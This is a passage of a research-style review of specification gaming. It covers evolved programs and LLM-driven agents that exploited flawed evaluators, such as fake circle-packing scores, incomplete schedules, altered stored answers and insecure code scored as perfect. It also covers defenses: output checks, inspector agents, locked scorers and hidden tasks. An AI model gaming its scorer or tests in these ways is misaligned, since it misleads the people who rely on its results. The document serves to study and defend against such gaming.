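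Unlike a scheduler that leaves out 297 transactions, these agents did solve more of the tasks they were scored on. They are more like Thompson's tone circuit, which worked well on the patch of silicon where it had evolved. On a second benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept about a third of its security gain on unfamiliar tasks, but that was one task out of 28.

Yu and colleagues got an even more misleading result from a variant of their own system in which the model that edited the harness could read the grader's raw error messages. The system accepted any edit that did not reduce the share of working programs. The evolved agent scored 100 percent for both function and security on 30 tasks where the original agent had scored 46.7 percent, but the researchers read the code it wrote and found that it was not secure.

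All the protections for the scoring files were in place, so the agent had not rewritten the grader. Yu and colleagues blame the rule used to accept edits, which relied on the same tasks that the editing model was working on. They do not explain how insecure code blocked every attack. The code may have stopped the particular attack in each test without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Whether stronger models exploit more

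Ishibashi and colleagues report that more capable models produced more exploits. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents to write the mutations. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A second agent inspected every candidate program for signs of exploiting the evaluator. It flagged about 17 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 8 percent in another, but none of the weaker model's.

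The weaker model wrote far fewer programs, but that does not explain why inspection found no exploits among them. Its four inspected runs produced about 376 programs, and at a rate of 8 percent, around 30 would have been exploits. The inspecting agent also used the weaker model and could have missed some, but the runs without inspection show the same difference. In those runs, the weaker model never got an impossible score, while the stronger one got scores above 10 billion.

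A little geometry shows which scores are impossible. The circles do not overlap, so their total area is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size. If r is a circle's radius, this gives

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The best known packings reach about 2.636, and any score above 2.88 must come from an error or an exploit.

This is good evidence for these two models on this task, but it covers only two runs per setting. Poudel and colleagues recommend a more capable model because it would be more likely to respect limits that the software does not enforce, but they did not test this. Both could be right, because a more capable model may be better at finding exploits and still use them less often. Oved and colleagues repeated part of their audit with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no scheduling exploits among 118 winning programs,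 though three Cloudcast winners gave false prices.

### Checks on outputs

After finding the missing characters, Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator check that each policy returned the right number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. A policy that fails is now invalid and gets no score, so it can't become a parent. This closed the gap, and applying the check to the two policies whose results had looked perfect revealed their true quality.

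Such checks can take little compute. Oved and colleagues went through the 200 programs from each scheduling run in order and re-ran a program only if its recorded score would beat the best valid program so far, which took about six re-runs per search. They suggest storing one number per candidate for how much of the task it completed. The logs for PRISM already contained such a number, which let them exclude the servers that answered only 2 percent of requests.

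Output checks are limited because someone has to think of each one. For example, checking that a Cloudcast plan delivers all its data does not show whether the plan has changed the prices.

### A second agent as inspector

An inspecting agent can in principle notice exploits that nobody listed beforehand. Vesper bars any program its inspector flags from becoming a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues write that this improved the stronger model's results, but their figures do not show an improvement. In one setting, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without inspection, and in the other it was 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without.

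Inspection also used part of the budget, so in the first setting the system produced 338 programs with it and 452 without. For the runs without inspection, the researchers ignored every score above 3 when they reported the best result. Exploits could still become parents in those runs, yet the search found equally good packings. The rule worked because these exploits had absurdly high scores. A program that faked a score of 2.7 would have passed it and looked like a new record.

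Before an AlphaEvolve run starts, an agent reads the evaluation function and looks for weaknesses that have led to exploits in the past. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent useful for common problems, but exploits still often appeared during runs. Users typically ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the best solutions, corrected the evaluator and started again. One user said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

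Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an edit fits only the tasks in the search. They show the model the edit but not the failures that prompted it, since almost any edit can seem reasonable as a response to a real failure. To test the model, they designed 11 kinds of deliberate overfitting, such as code that recognises particular tasks by name, to plant in otherwise normal edits. They also included harmless edits that look suspicious, to see whether the model would reject them. They describe this test in detail but give no detection rates.

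### Locked scorers and hidden tasks

To stop agents from editing the scorer, Yu and colleagues run every evaluation in an isolated container with no network access. They also save the scoring files before each edit and restore them afterwards. Evolution is allowed to change the harness's own tests, so the system checks that every test in the parent is still present in its offspring, because deleting a failing test would otherwise be the easiest way to pass it. Poudel and colleagues propose that OpenEvolve similarly reject edits outside the permitted region and tell the model where that region is.

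These measures prevent a program from changing its score directly, but they can't make the score a better measure of the goal. The misleading 100 percent result occurred with all of Yu and colleagues' protections switched on.

Hidden tasks can reveal whether an improvement comes from memorising the visible ones. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model improves an agent's harness using 160 visible tasks. The researchers then freeze the harness and score it on 448 others. The best model raised the hidden score from 29.7 to 46.3, so at least that much of its improvement did not come from memorising the visible tasks. However, both sets come from the same five benchmarks, so a harness could still benefit from quirks that all the tasks in a benchmark share.

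Moving an agent to a different benchmark is a harder test. Yu and colleagues' main system keeps general tools separate from code written for one benchmark, and includes a step that looks for hardcoded details and deletes them or moves them out of the general part. An agent evolved on SecRepoBench solved 57.1 percent of the tasks on another benchmark both correctly and securely, up from 42.9 percent for the original agent. When an agent evolved on the other benchmark was tested on SecRepoBench, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.0 percent. But on unfamiliar crash types in SecRepoBench, the system kept only 55 percent of its security gain from evolution.

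Hidden tasks catch programs that fit particular questions, but they would not have exposed most of the other exploits in this section, which relied on flaws in the scoring. A scorer that accepts a schedule with only 3 of 300 transactions will accept an equally incomplete schedule for a new set of 300. Redefining the length of a list works on any problem where the evaluator relies on that length. Catching these exploits requires checks on the output.

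### A world that consists of its evaluator

In the older simulated worlds, researchers could usually tell whether a flaw lay in the score or in the rules. Sims could fix his falling towers by measuring speed differently, and his twitching swimmers by correcting the physics. His creatures could push on blocks and water, but they could not change the code that measured their speed. Even the Avida organisms that stopped replicating during Ofria's test could not change the rule that compared them with their parents.

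Programs evolved against tests often share files, memory and data types with the code that scores them, which can make it hard to tell whether a flaw is in the score or in the rules. When GenProg's program deleted the target files, the flaw could have been in the score, which gave full marks for missing files, or in the rules, which let programs delete them. Fixing either would have solved the problem. The redefined list is just as hard to classify, because Python allowed the new definition and the evaluator relied on it.

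An older case shows that this does not depend on language models. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately making a legal move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

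A container with locked scoring files separates programs from the code that scores them, a separation that Sims's creatures had from the start. Programs can still exploit gaps in the tests, just as the creatures exploited errors in the physics. But some programming tasks are easier to check than simulated physics, because a researcher can state exactly what a correct answer is. A sorting program's output is correct if it is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Nobody has a comparable check for whether code is secure, so Yu and colleagues had to read the code to learn that their perfect score was wrong.

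## The published catalogues of cases and what they can show

Many of the cases described so far appear in three collections that researchers often cite when they warn about specification gaming. The collections are good evidence that it happens with many kinds of search and many kinds of flaw, but they can't show how often it happens, because the cases were chosen for being surprising.

### How researchers put the collections together

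Lehman and colleagues compiled the oldest collection by asking for stories on mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose from them a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts come from people who took part in the experiments.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its 32 anecdotes into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled biology. Only the first two groups consist mainly of exploits. Elbow-walking is in the third and Tierra's parasites are in the fourth, so not all 32 anecdotes are cases of specification gaming.

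Victoria Krakovna started the second collection in 2018 as a public spreadsheet that merged several earlier lists. Anyone can propose an addition through a form, and Krakovna checks whether it fits the definition. A copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024 has 62 entries, and none of its dated cases is later than 2021. Most entries are a sentence or two long, and their sources range from journal articles to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum's owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting things with its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

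In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel that extends the first collection to the rest of machine learning, with 26 anecdotes. Ten come from interviews, papers and other public material, and 16 include accounts or details that researchers supplied for the collection. The organisers posted a call on social media and wrote to people who had told them such stories before. They mostly left out experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. As in the first collection, some anecdotes are successes, including four about superhuman play in games.

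The three totals add up to 120, but many cases appear more than once. Of the 62 entries in the copied spreadsheet, 17 are also in the first collection and another six are in the third. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise the first and third collections, and Krakovna worked on the third and the spreadsheet. Clune also took part in several of the experiments in the first collection, including those with the six-legged robot and the soft robots. It makes sense for compilers to start with stories they already know, but because of this overlap the three collections are not independent surveys.

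### A brake, a crash and two tricks in Q*bert

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for stopping planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking force on the drums. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

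Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space, and in some formats a number too large for that space starts again from zero. For example, adding one to a 16-bit counter at its maximum of 65,535 gives 0. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved software created forces so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed in this way and sometimes returned a force of zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so an enormous force could earn a perfect score.

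A plane with no force acting on it would not slow down, so the error presumably affected the calculation of stress without preventing the simulated plane from stopping. The published account does not explain this.

The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents could make such distant moves because its network chose coordinates using an exponential function, which turns small changes in input into huge changes on the board. An input of 5 gives about 148, and an input of 20 gives about 485 million. An opponent that stored every square of a board 485 million squares wide and high would need memory for more than 10¹⁷ squares.

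The weakness was in both the opponents' programs and the competition's rule that a crash counted as a loss. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar case from 2008, in which evolved players of a strategy game developed ways to crash the game itself. Players that lost were more likely to be deleted, so crashing the game was safer than finishing it.

A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution to train agents for Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player moves around a set of platforms, and the agents found two exploits. In one, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, collected the points, and repeated this until the test ended after 100,000 frames. In the other, the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, and instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink and kept adding points. The second exploit raised the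 best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it must have restarted from zero about nine times.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole like this doesn't matter if researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can find ways to score highly. But researchers also use Atari scores to compare algorithms. An algorithm that happens to find the blinking platforms scores about 40 times the previous record, which is very weak evidence of how well it plays.

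In another case from the first collection, which involved no bug, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to work out the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored layouts with a standard measure from geology of how well the waves align. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert immediately dismissed them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. Probably many arrangements would produce similar echoes, and geologists rule most of them out using knowledge that the score did not include.

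The table lists these cases alongside three discussed earlier: the game robots that climbed walls, the carbon atoms, and the networks that had to tell food from poison.

| Case | Intended goal | What evolved | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake | Stop a plane quickly and gently | Forces too large for the simulator to store | Large forces overflowed to zero | None reported |
| Tic-tac-toe | Get five in a row | Distant moves that crashed opponents | Opponents ran out of memory and forfeited | None reported |
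| Game robots | Go around walls | A wiggle that climbed them | Bug in the game engine | Developers fixed the bug |
| Q*bert, jumping | Complete levels | Repeated jumps with an enemy | Accounts differ | None reported |
| Q*bert, blinking | Complete levels | A sequence that brought endless points | Unexplained bug in the game | None reported |
| Carbon atoms | Find new low-energy structures | All atoms at one point | Energy model allowed overlap | Physicists patched the model, then evolution found another gap |
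| Food and poison | Learn which objects are safe | Treating each object as the opposite of the last | Food and poison always alternated | Researchers randomised the order |
| Rock layouts | Infer the rock underground | Chaotic piles of rock | Score lacked geologists' knowledge | None reported |

Only two of the eight rows include a repair that worked. The other flaws may have been easy to fix, but the collections are a poor source for learning which repairs succeed.

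The first collection also includes a case in which a bug made the task harder. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air, when evolution suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its target by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little at a time. The warning sign here was slow progress, whereas Feldt became suspicious because progress was too fast.

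### Judges, imitated worlds and borrowed help

Some of the cases that Dharna and colleagues describe closely resemble older ones. In one, a simulated humanoid learned to slide along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground. The researchers had removed the rule that ended a test when the robot fell, and were using a search that rewarded unusual gaits.

Other cases involve parts of an experiment that Sims's creatures never had, such as a human judge. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

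Language models used as evaluators can also be misled. In ACES, a system built by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The labels determined a puzzle's place in an archive based on MAP-Elites, and the aim was to fill the archive with every combination of ten skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments to simple scripts with false claims that they required skills such as tree traversal. The second model repeated these claims in its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive.

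This is more extreme than the near-copies in the Minecraft grid, because an ACES puzzle could reach a new cell without having the feature at all. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that would make a language model answer unsafely. Some of the prompts were so strange that the model scoring the answers began to rate safe ones as unsafe. The researchers replaced it with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool.

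The simulated world can be a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one to imitate the game Doom, then evolved a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped monsters from firing, even when a fireball had already begun to form, but these don't work in the real game. Hand-written simulators have similar reality gaps, but here the faulty rule came from training rather than from a programmer.

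In the strategy game StarCraft II, some agents learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well, and the agents received the reward for its fighting. The researchers responded by changing what happened at the boundary of that area.

The catalogues also include programs evolved with language models. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, reported that it found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. He reported that it also returned types of number that the scoring code was not written to handle.

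A controller trained to keep plasma stable in a Swiss fusion reactor did so using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to do it again because the mechanical strain could have damaged expensive equipment. The team retrained the controller without those coils. As with the rock layouts, the experts knew something that nobody had included in the score.

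### Details that change in the retelling

A first-hand account is better evidence than a story passed around at conferences, but the collections sometimes disagree about the same case. Lehman and colleagues describe the networks in the food-and-poison experiment as meeting various objects, such as an apple and a mushroom. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes networks that classify edible and poisonous mushrooms and ignore the features of the "input images", so someone who had read only that entry would imagine an image classifier.

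The accounts of Q*bert differ in a more important way. Lehman and colleagues attribute the repeated jumping to a known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to the spreadsheet, killing the enemy gave the agent enough points for an extra life. If the spreadsheet is right, the game was working as designed, and the flaw was a scoring rule that made the jump worthwhile.

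Credit for a discovery can also change as the story is retold. Lehman and colleagues name Charles Ofria as the discoverer of the Avida organisms that stopped replicating during tests, and cite a 2001 paper for the wider research he was doing. The spreadsheet lists that paper as the original source of the story, and Dharna and colleagues credit the discovery to the paper's authors as a group. These changes can send a reader to the wrong source for the details.

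Some entries are almost impossible to check. One describes an evolved image classifier that inferred the correct labels from where the pictures were stored on a hard drive, apparently by timing how long it took to read them. The source is a 2013 comment on Hacker News. The story is plausible, since an evolved program can use any signal that reaches it, but it is much weaker evidence than Thompson's circuit, which he examined cell by cell.

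### What the missing experiments hide

The collections can't be used to work out how often digital evolution produces surprises, because they don't include a count of the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Even so, Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common, and Dharna and colleagues call creativity and even mischief "the rule and not the exception". Many people in the field would probably agree from experience.

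Suppose researchers had run 10,000 evolutionary experiments by the time of the first call for submissions. There would have been 200 cases if 2 percent of the experiments had produced an exploit, and 6,000 if 60 percent had. Either number would easily have been enough for 90 submissions and a collection of 32.

The selection could also hide exploits, because people can only report the ones they notice. A robot that walks up a wall is hard to miss, but a circuit that does slightly better than it should because of a small error in its test might be published as an ordinary improvement. The collections therefore over-represent exploits that are absurd enough to be funny, which may not be the most common or the most harmful kind.

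The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models can "supercharge" the older failures. Their cases show that exploits still occur with language models, which have also made new kinds possible. To show that exploits have become more frequent, the paper would need to report rates for older and newer methods on comparable tasks.

The collections are much stronger evidence that exploits occur under more than one kind of algorithm. For example, the spreadsheet includes a reinforcement learning agent that could modify its own body. It developed extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Sims's evolved towers had done much the same more than twenty years earlier. A few reliable cases like these are enough to establish the point, even if many uneventful experiments went unreported.

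### Why journals seldom printed them

Lehman and colleagues think many exploits went unpublished for three main reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider it out of place in a paper. The exploits usually had little to do with the research question, or got in the way of answering it. And researchers normally report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, partly because reviewers often punish those who don't.

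The published reports on the soft robots probably left out the time-step fault because it did not bear on the research question and because, once the researchers had corrected it, it may have looked like any other bug. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable after someone has explained it.

Researchers were more likely to publish an exploit when it bore on the question they were studying. Two examples are Bird and Layzell's accidental radio and the false scores in the 2026 work on program evolution.

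### What a frequency study would record

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. They also mention measuring physiological signals while people work, which would avoid relying on memory. But surprise is a poor measure of exploits. Elbow-walking surprised the team but wasn't an exploit, and an experienced researcher might expect an exploit such as a tall creature falling over.

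A better study would follow projects from the beginning and record at least the following:

- what the designer wants, and examples of results the designer would reject, written down before the first run
- every version of the score and the simulator, including those that the researchers later abandoned
- the number of runs, with the failed and uneventful ones
- which candidates someone inspected, and how that person chose them
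- where the flaw was in each exploit, and whether the exploit ranked first in its run
- each repair, and whether another exploit followed.

Writing down the intended behaviour early would keep anyone from inventing an intention afterwards. Researchers should inspect a random sample as well as the highest scorers, since they would otherwise miss exploits with ordinary scores. Ideally, someone who did not build the experiment would also judge the doubtful cases.

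A study of how common exploits are would need to choose whether to count candidates or runs. One run can contain thousands of descendants of a single exploit, so the share of candidates that exploit a flaw may be far larger or smaller than the share of runs affected. For someone who only uses the best result, the most useful figure is probably the share of runs in which an exploit ranks first.

Forty runs without an exploit can't rule out a true rate slightly below 7 percent on that task, because even at 7 percent the probability of seeing no exploit would be 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5 percent. More runs would narrow the range for that task, but they would all share the same score and simulator. In their 2026 audit, Oved and colleagues found very different rates from one task to the next. An estimate for the whole field would therefore need many tasks, chosen before anyone knew which had flaws, for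 example by including every project that several laboratories start in a given year.

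## Why selection finds unintended solutions

The published cases can't show how often exploits occur, but simple arithmetic explains much of why they do. A search tests enough candidates to find a rare exploit, selection then spreads it through the population, and choosing the highest scores favours candidates whose scores are wrongly high, all without any candidate needing to understand its score.

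### The chance of hitting an exploit

Suppose a fraction q of all possible candidates hit some exploit. If a search draws N candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them hits it is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in 100,000 and N is 60,100, the number of evaluations in each Minecraft run in *Evolving Flying Machines in Minecraft Using Quality Diversity*, the chance that a run hits the exploit at least once is about 45 percent. Over 30 such runs, the chance of never hitting it is about one in 70 million. A designer who tested the score on 100 random candidates beforehand would have had a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the exploit, which helps explain why exploits surprise designers.

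Evolutionary searches build new candidates from earlier ones, which can make rare designs much easier to find. In the Minecraft experiments, a genome held three numbers for each position in a small box. They set whether the position held a block, the block's type and the direction it faced. The chance that a random genome puts two observers, two sticky pistons and two slime blocks in six particular positions, all facing the right way, is about one in 4 billion. Many other arrangements also fly, but random sampling would succeed often only if there were a great many of them. Ordinary evolution found a flying machine in 14 of 30 runs with observers. Its lineages typically went from standing still to shaking to flying, and a mutated shaking structure is much more likely to fly than a random structure.

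So q changes during a run, and it rises when selection rewards steps towards the exploit. With Sims's falling creatures, for example, every increase in height raised the score.

The same process also produces results that people value. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describing its learning as millions of tiny discoveries stacked on top of one another. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them and used its own instead.

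### How one exploit fills a population

Suppose a population has 1,000 candidates, and in each generation the top 100 leave ten offspring each, which replace the whole population. One candidate finds an exploit that gives it the best score, and its offspring inherit the exploit exactly. The next generation has 10 copies, the second has 100, and the third has 1,000. A researcher who looked at the population every ten generations could miss the exploit's entire spread.

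Mutation slows the spread of an exploit. If only half the offspring keep it, an average of 5 candidates have it after one generation, 25 after two and 125 after three. Because 125 exceeds the 100 places for parents, every later candidate has a parent with the exploit, though half the candidates lose it again. If only one in ten offspring keep it, the average number of candidates with the exploit stays at one, and there is a 35 percent chance that it disappears in the first generation.

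Exploits that still work after mutation spread most easily. A tall tower still falls over if a mutation makes it slightly longer or thinner, but a small change in timing can trip a walking creature.

An exploit can take over a population without being the best possible solution. It only has to beat the other solutions present at the time, as the swimmers that gave one push did.

### Selecting for error

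The next calculation concerns what a high score is worth. Write

score = V + E,

where V is the value the designer intended to measure and E is the error. Suppose both vary around zero, follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. Among candidates with the same high score, the average share of the score that reflects real value is

var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

where var is the variance, the square of the spread. If V and E have equal spreads, the share is one half, so candidates that score 4 have an average real value of 2. If the error's spread is three times larger, its variance is nine times larger and the share falls to one tenth.

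The highest scorer is still the best choice here, but its score greatly overstates its quality. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The calculation above is an example of the regressional variant, in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors.

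Value and error are often related, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the result to normal variables with a covariance c, which is positive if V and E tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For very high scores, the share becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c).

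They assume that value varies more than error, which guarantees a positive share. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. For example, if var(V) is 1, var(E) is 9 and c is −2, the share is −1/6, so candidates that score 6 are on average one point worse than a random candidate. This can happen when whatever inflates the score also makes the candidate worse, as when a creature becomes too tall and rigid to walk.

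The effect of a scoring error on evolution also depends on whether offspring inherit the benefit. A robot that benefits from a flaw in the simulator passes that benefit on, and later mutations can increase it, whereas a robot that scored well because of a lucky starting position has ordinary offspring. Repeating a test averages out luck but doesn't remove the flaw.

### Rare errors that are very large

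The variance of the error can be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose that V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score equals V except when a candidate hits an exploit worth 100 points, which happens to one in 100,000 and is unrelated to real value. The variance of the error is only about 0.1, so the formula for normal errors would attribute 91 percent of a high score to real value. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and value is 0.95.

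| Minimum score to be selected | Selected candidates using the exploit | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 percent | 3.3 |
| 4 | 24 percent | 3.2 |
| 5 | 97 percent | 0.1 |

Selecting candidates above 3 works very well. Raising the minimum to 5 removes nearly all the good candidates and none of the exploits.

The tail of an error's distribution describes how quickly large errors become rare. If V and E are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an average candidate with an error of 10. If E is heavy-tailed instead, a huge error is the more likely explanation, and the score gives almost no information about the candidate's value.

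Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for candidates selected above a threshold. They assume that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average, and that the error is subexponential. Roughly, this means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the error's by a large enough margin: for some power p greater than 1,

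tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t)

must approach zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises without limit, the average value of the selected candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. Extreme selection then achieves nothing.

But they also prove that the average value of the selected candidates grows without limit if V and E are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

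The exploit in the table has a maximum size, so the theorem about heavy tails doesn't strictly apply to it. If the selection threshold could be set well above 100, real value would matter again. But in the range where most candidates score, the exploit behaves like a heavy tail.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also assume that value and error are independent, but they study what happens before selection reaches the limit. If real value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, average value rises with selection and then levels off. With a power-law error, which has a heavier tail, average value rises and then drops sharply. When value and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail, and the score becomes an excellent guide to value if the error's tail is lighter.

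They also derive a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and value, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

For a correlation of 0.99, this is 14 percent. Keeping only the top tenth, as in the takeover example, would require a correlation of about 0.995. The rule comes from cases where value has an upper limit. In their example with two power laws, the harm began only under much stronger selection.

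Independence is the weakest assumption in these theorems. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre candidates, with V between −1 and 1, have any error. The error is normal and averages zero for every V, but selection still can't raise the average value indefinitely, because the easiest way to a very high score is a mediocre candidate with a large error. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a candidate at the top of the mediocre range needs the smallest error.)

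In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has the same average and variance for all candidates, but a heavier tail for worse ones. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the selected candidates falls without limit. The evolved aircraft brake had a similar problem, since only dangerously large forces triggered the simulator's error.

In a simulated world, the size of an error can easily depend on something that candidates control. In Sims's first simulator, for example, the energy error was much larger for fast twitching than for slow movements. A designer who checked the physics only at ordinary speeds could have missed the problem, but selection for speed favoured creatures outside that range, which is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

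The theorems treat selection as a single choice from a fixed distribution. Evolution also makes new candidates from the winners, so it can reach scores that no sample from the original distribution would contain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers agents that are themselves very good at maximising an imperfect reward. It proves that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying the reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, an imperfect reward can still improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The table likewise shows moderate selection helping and extreme selection failing.

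### Robots that drove in circles

These calculations assume that the search can reach exploits. Lehman and colleagues argue that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the intended solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems trained on rewards. A simple score cannot record everything the designer cares about, so many different behaviours receive the same score, and a system can often score highly with less computation by using the unwanted ones.

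In most experiments, it is hard to measure what share of the possible candidates behave in a given way, but they can be counted in a small experiment with real robots. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, put eight two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot gained virtual energy when it reached the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast their control settings to their neighbours more often and were less likely to accept settings from others.

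A textbook light-seeking robot, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, turns towards whichever side is brighter, so it approaches a light by swinging slightly left and right. Watson and colleagues hand-tuned a version to compare with their evolved robots. In many runs, the evolved robots instead kept turning in one direction and approached the lamp in loops, tightening or widening them according to the light. Other evolved robots approached it in reverse.

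Lehman and colleagues report that the spinning behaviour took up an extremely large part of the search space and the textbook solution a relatively tiny part. They give no figures, but the controller is simple enough for them to be estimated. Its only input from the sensors was which side was brighter. Each wheel had a basic speed and an adjustment that applied when the left side was brighter. These two speeds and two adjustments were whole numbers from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible settings.

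A robot's faster wheel determines which way it turns. In about 70 percent of the settings, the same wheel is faster whichever side is brighter, so the robot always turns the same way. In about 10 percent, it always turns towards the brighter side. In about 1 percent, it does so gently, with wheel speeds only one or two units apart. These figures compare kinds of movement rather than successful solutions, because some of the robots that always turn the same way would not reach the lamp.

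The starting point probably helped too. All the weights began at zero, and each mutation changed one of them by at most one unit. Changing one basic speed is enough to make a robot circle, but turning towards the brighter side in both cases takes at least three such changes.

But the looping robots did reach the lamp, so looping was not an exploit. They reached it more often on average than the hand-tuned robots, although with six runs of each the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Watson and colleagues thought looping might also work better at high speed, because the light sensors updated slowly, and might cope better with differences between robots. They gave its share of the search space as only one possible reason for its success. The experiment shows that an unexpected behaviour can be much more common in the search space than the textbook one, but it can't show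 how much of looping's success came from being common and how much from performing well.

Exploits are not always easy to find. The sequence that made the platforms blink in Q*bert was so obscure that the game's original developers did not know about it.

### Which repairs lasted

The table compares cases from the earlier sections by where the flaw was, whether the world had a set goal, and what happened after a repair.

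| Case | Place of the flaw | Set goal | Repair | Exploits after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Score | Yes | Let bodies settle before the test | None reported for walking |
| Twitching swimmers | Physics | Yes | More accurate time steps | None reported |
| Motionless "jumpers" | Score | Yes | Track the lowest block | Somersaults |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Score and physics | Yes | Patch the energy model | A different physical law broken |
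| Vibrating soft robots | Physics | Yes | Damping, minimum size, adjusted time steps | None reported |
| Avida organisms that stopped when tested | Test procedure | No, but a rule against faster copying | Random test inputs | Tasks performed only some of the time |
| PolyWorld cannibals | Rules of the world | No | Parents supply a newborn's energy | No more free energy, though some colonies remained |
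| Tierra program with doubled memory | Rules of the world | No | None reported | Does not apply |
| Cache policies that kept every token | Unchecked output | Yes | Comments marking code as off limits | The same edit in a later run |

In four of the eight cases with a repair, another exploit followed. The flaw was in the score in two of those four, in the test procedure in one, and in the other in a carbon model that served as both score and physics. The location of a flaw therefore does not clearly predict whether a repair will last.

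A better predictor of whether a repair works may be whether it removes the advantage or only one way of getting it. Krčah's second score for jumping still rewarded tall bodies, and random inputs in Avida still left a large reward for any organism that passed its single test. In contrast, Sims and Yaeger eliminated the free energy, Sims by correcting the integration method and Yaeger by making parents supply the energy for births. Ofria's final repair also addressed the advantage directly, measuring it by tracking replication rates along each lineage.

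The discovery formula gives another reason to expect new exploits. Suppose a world has five separate exploits, each with a q of one in 100,000. A search of 60,100 independent candidates has a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one of them. Repairing one exploit lowers that chance only to 91 percent.

The table can't show how often repairs fail in general, because researchers may not have looked for further exploits after the last repair they mention.

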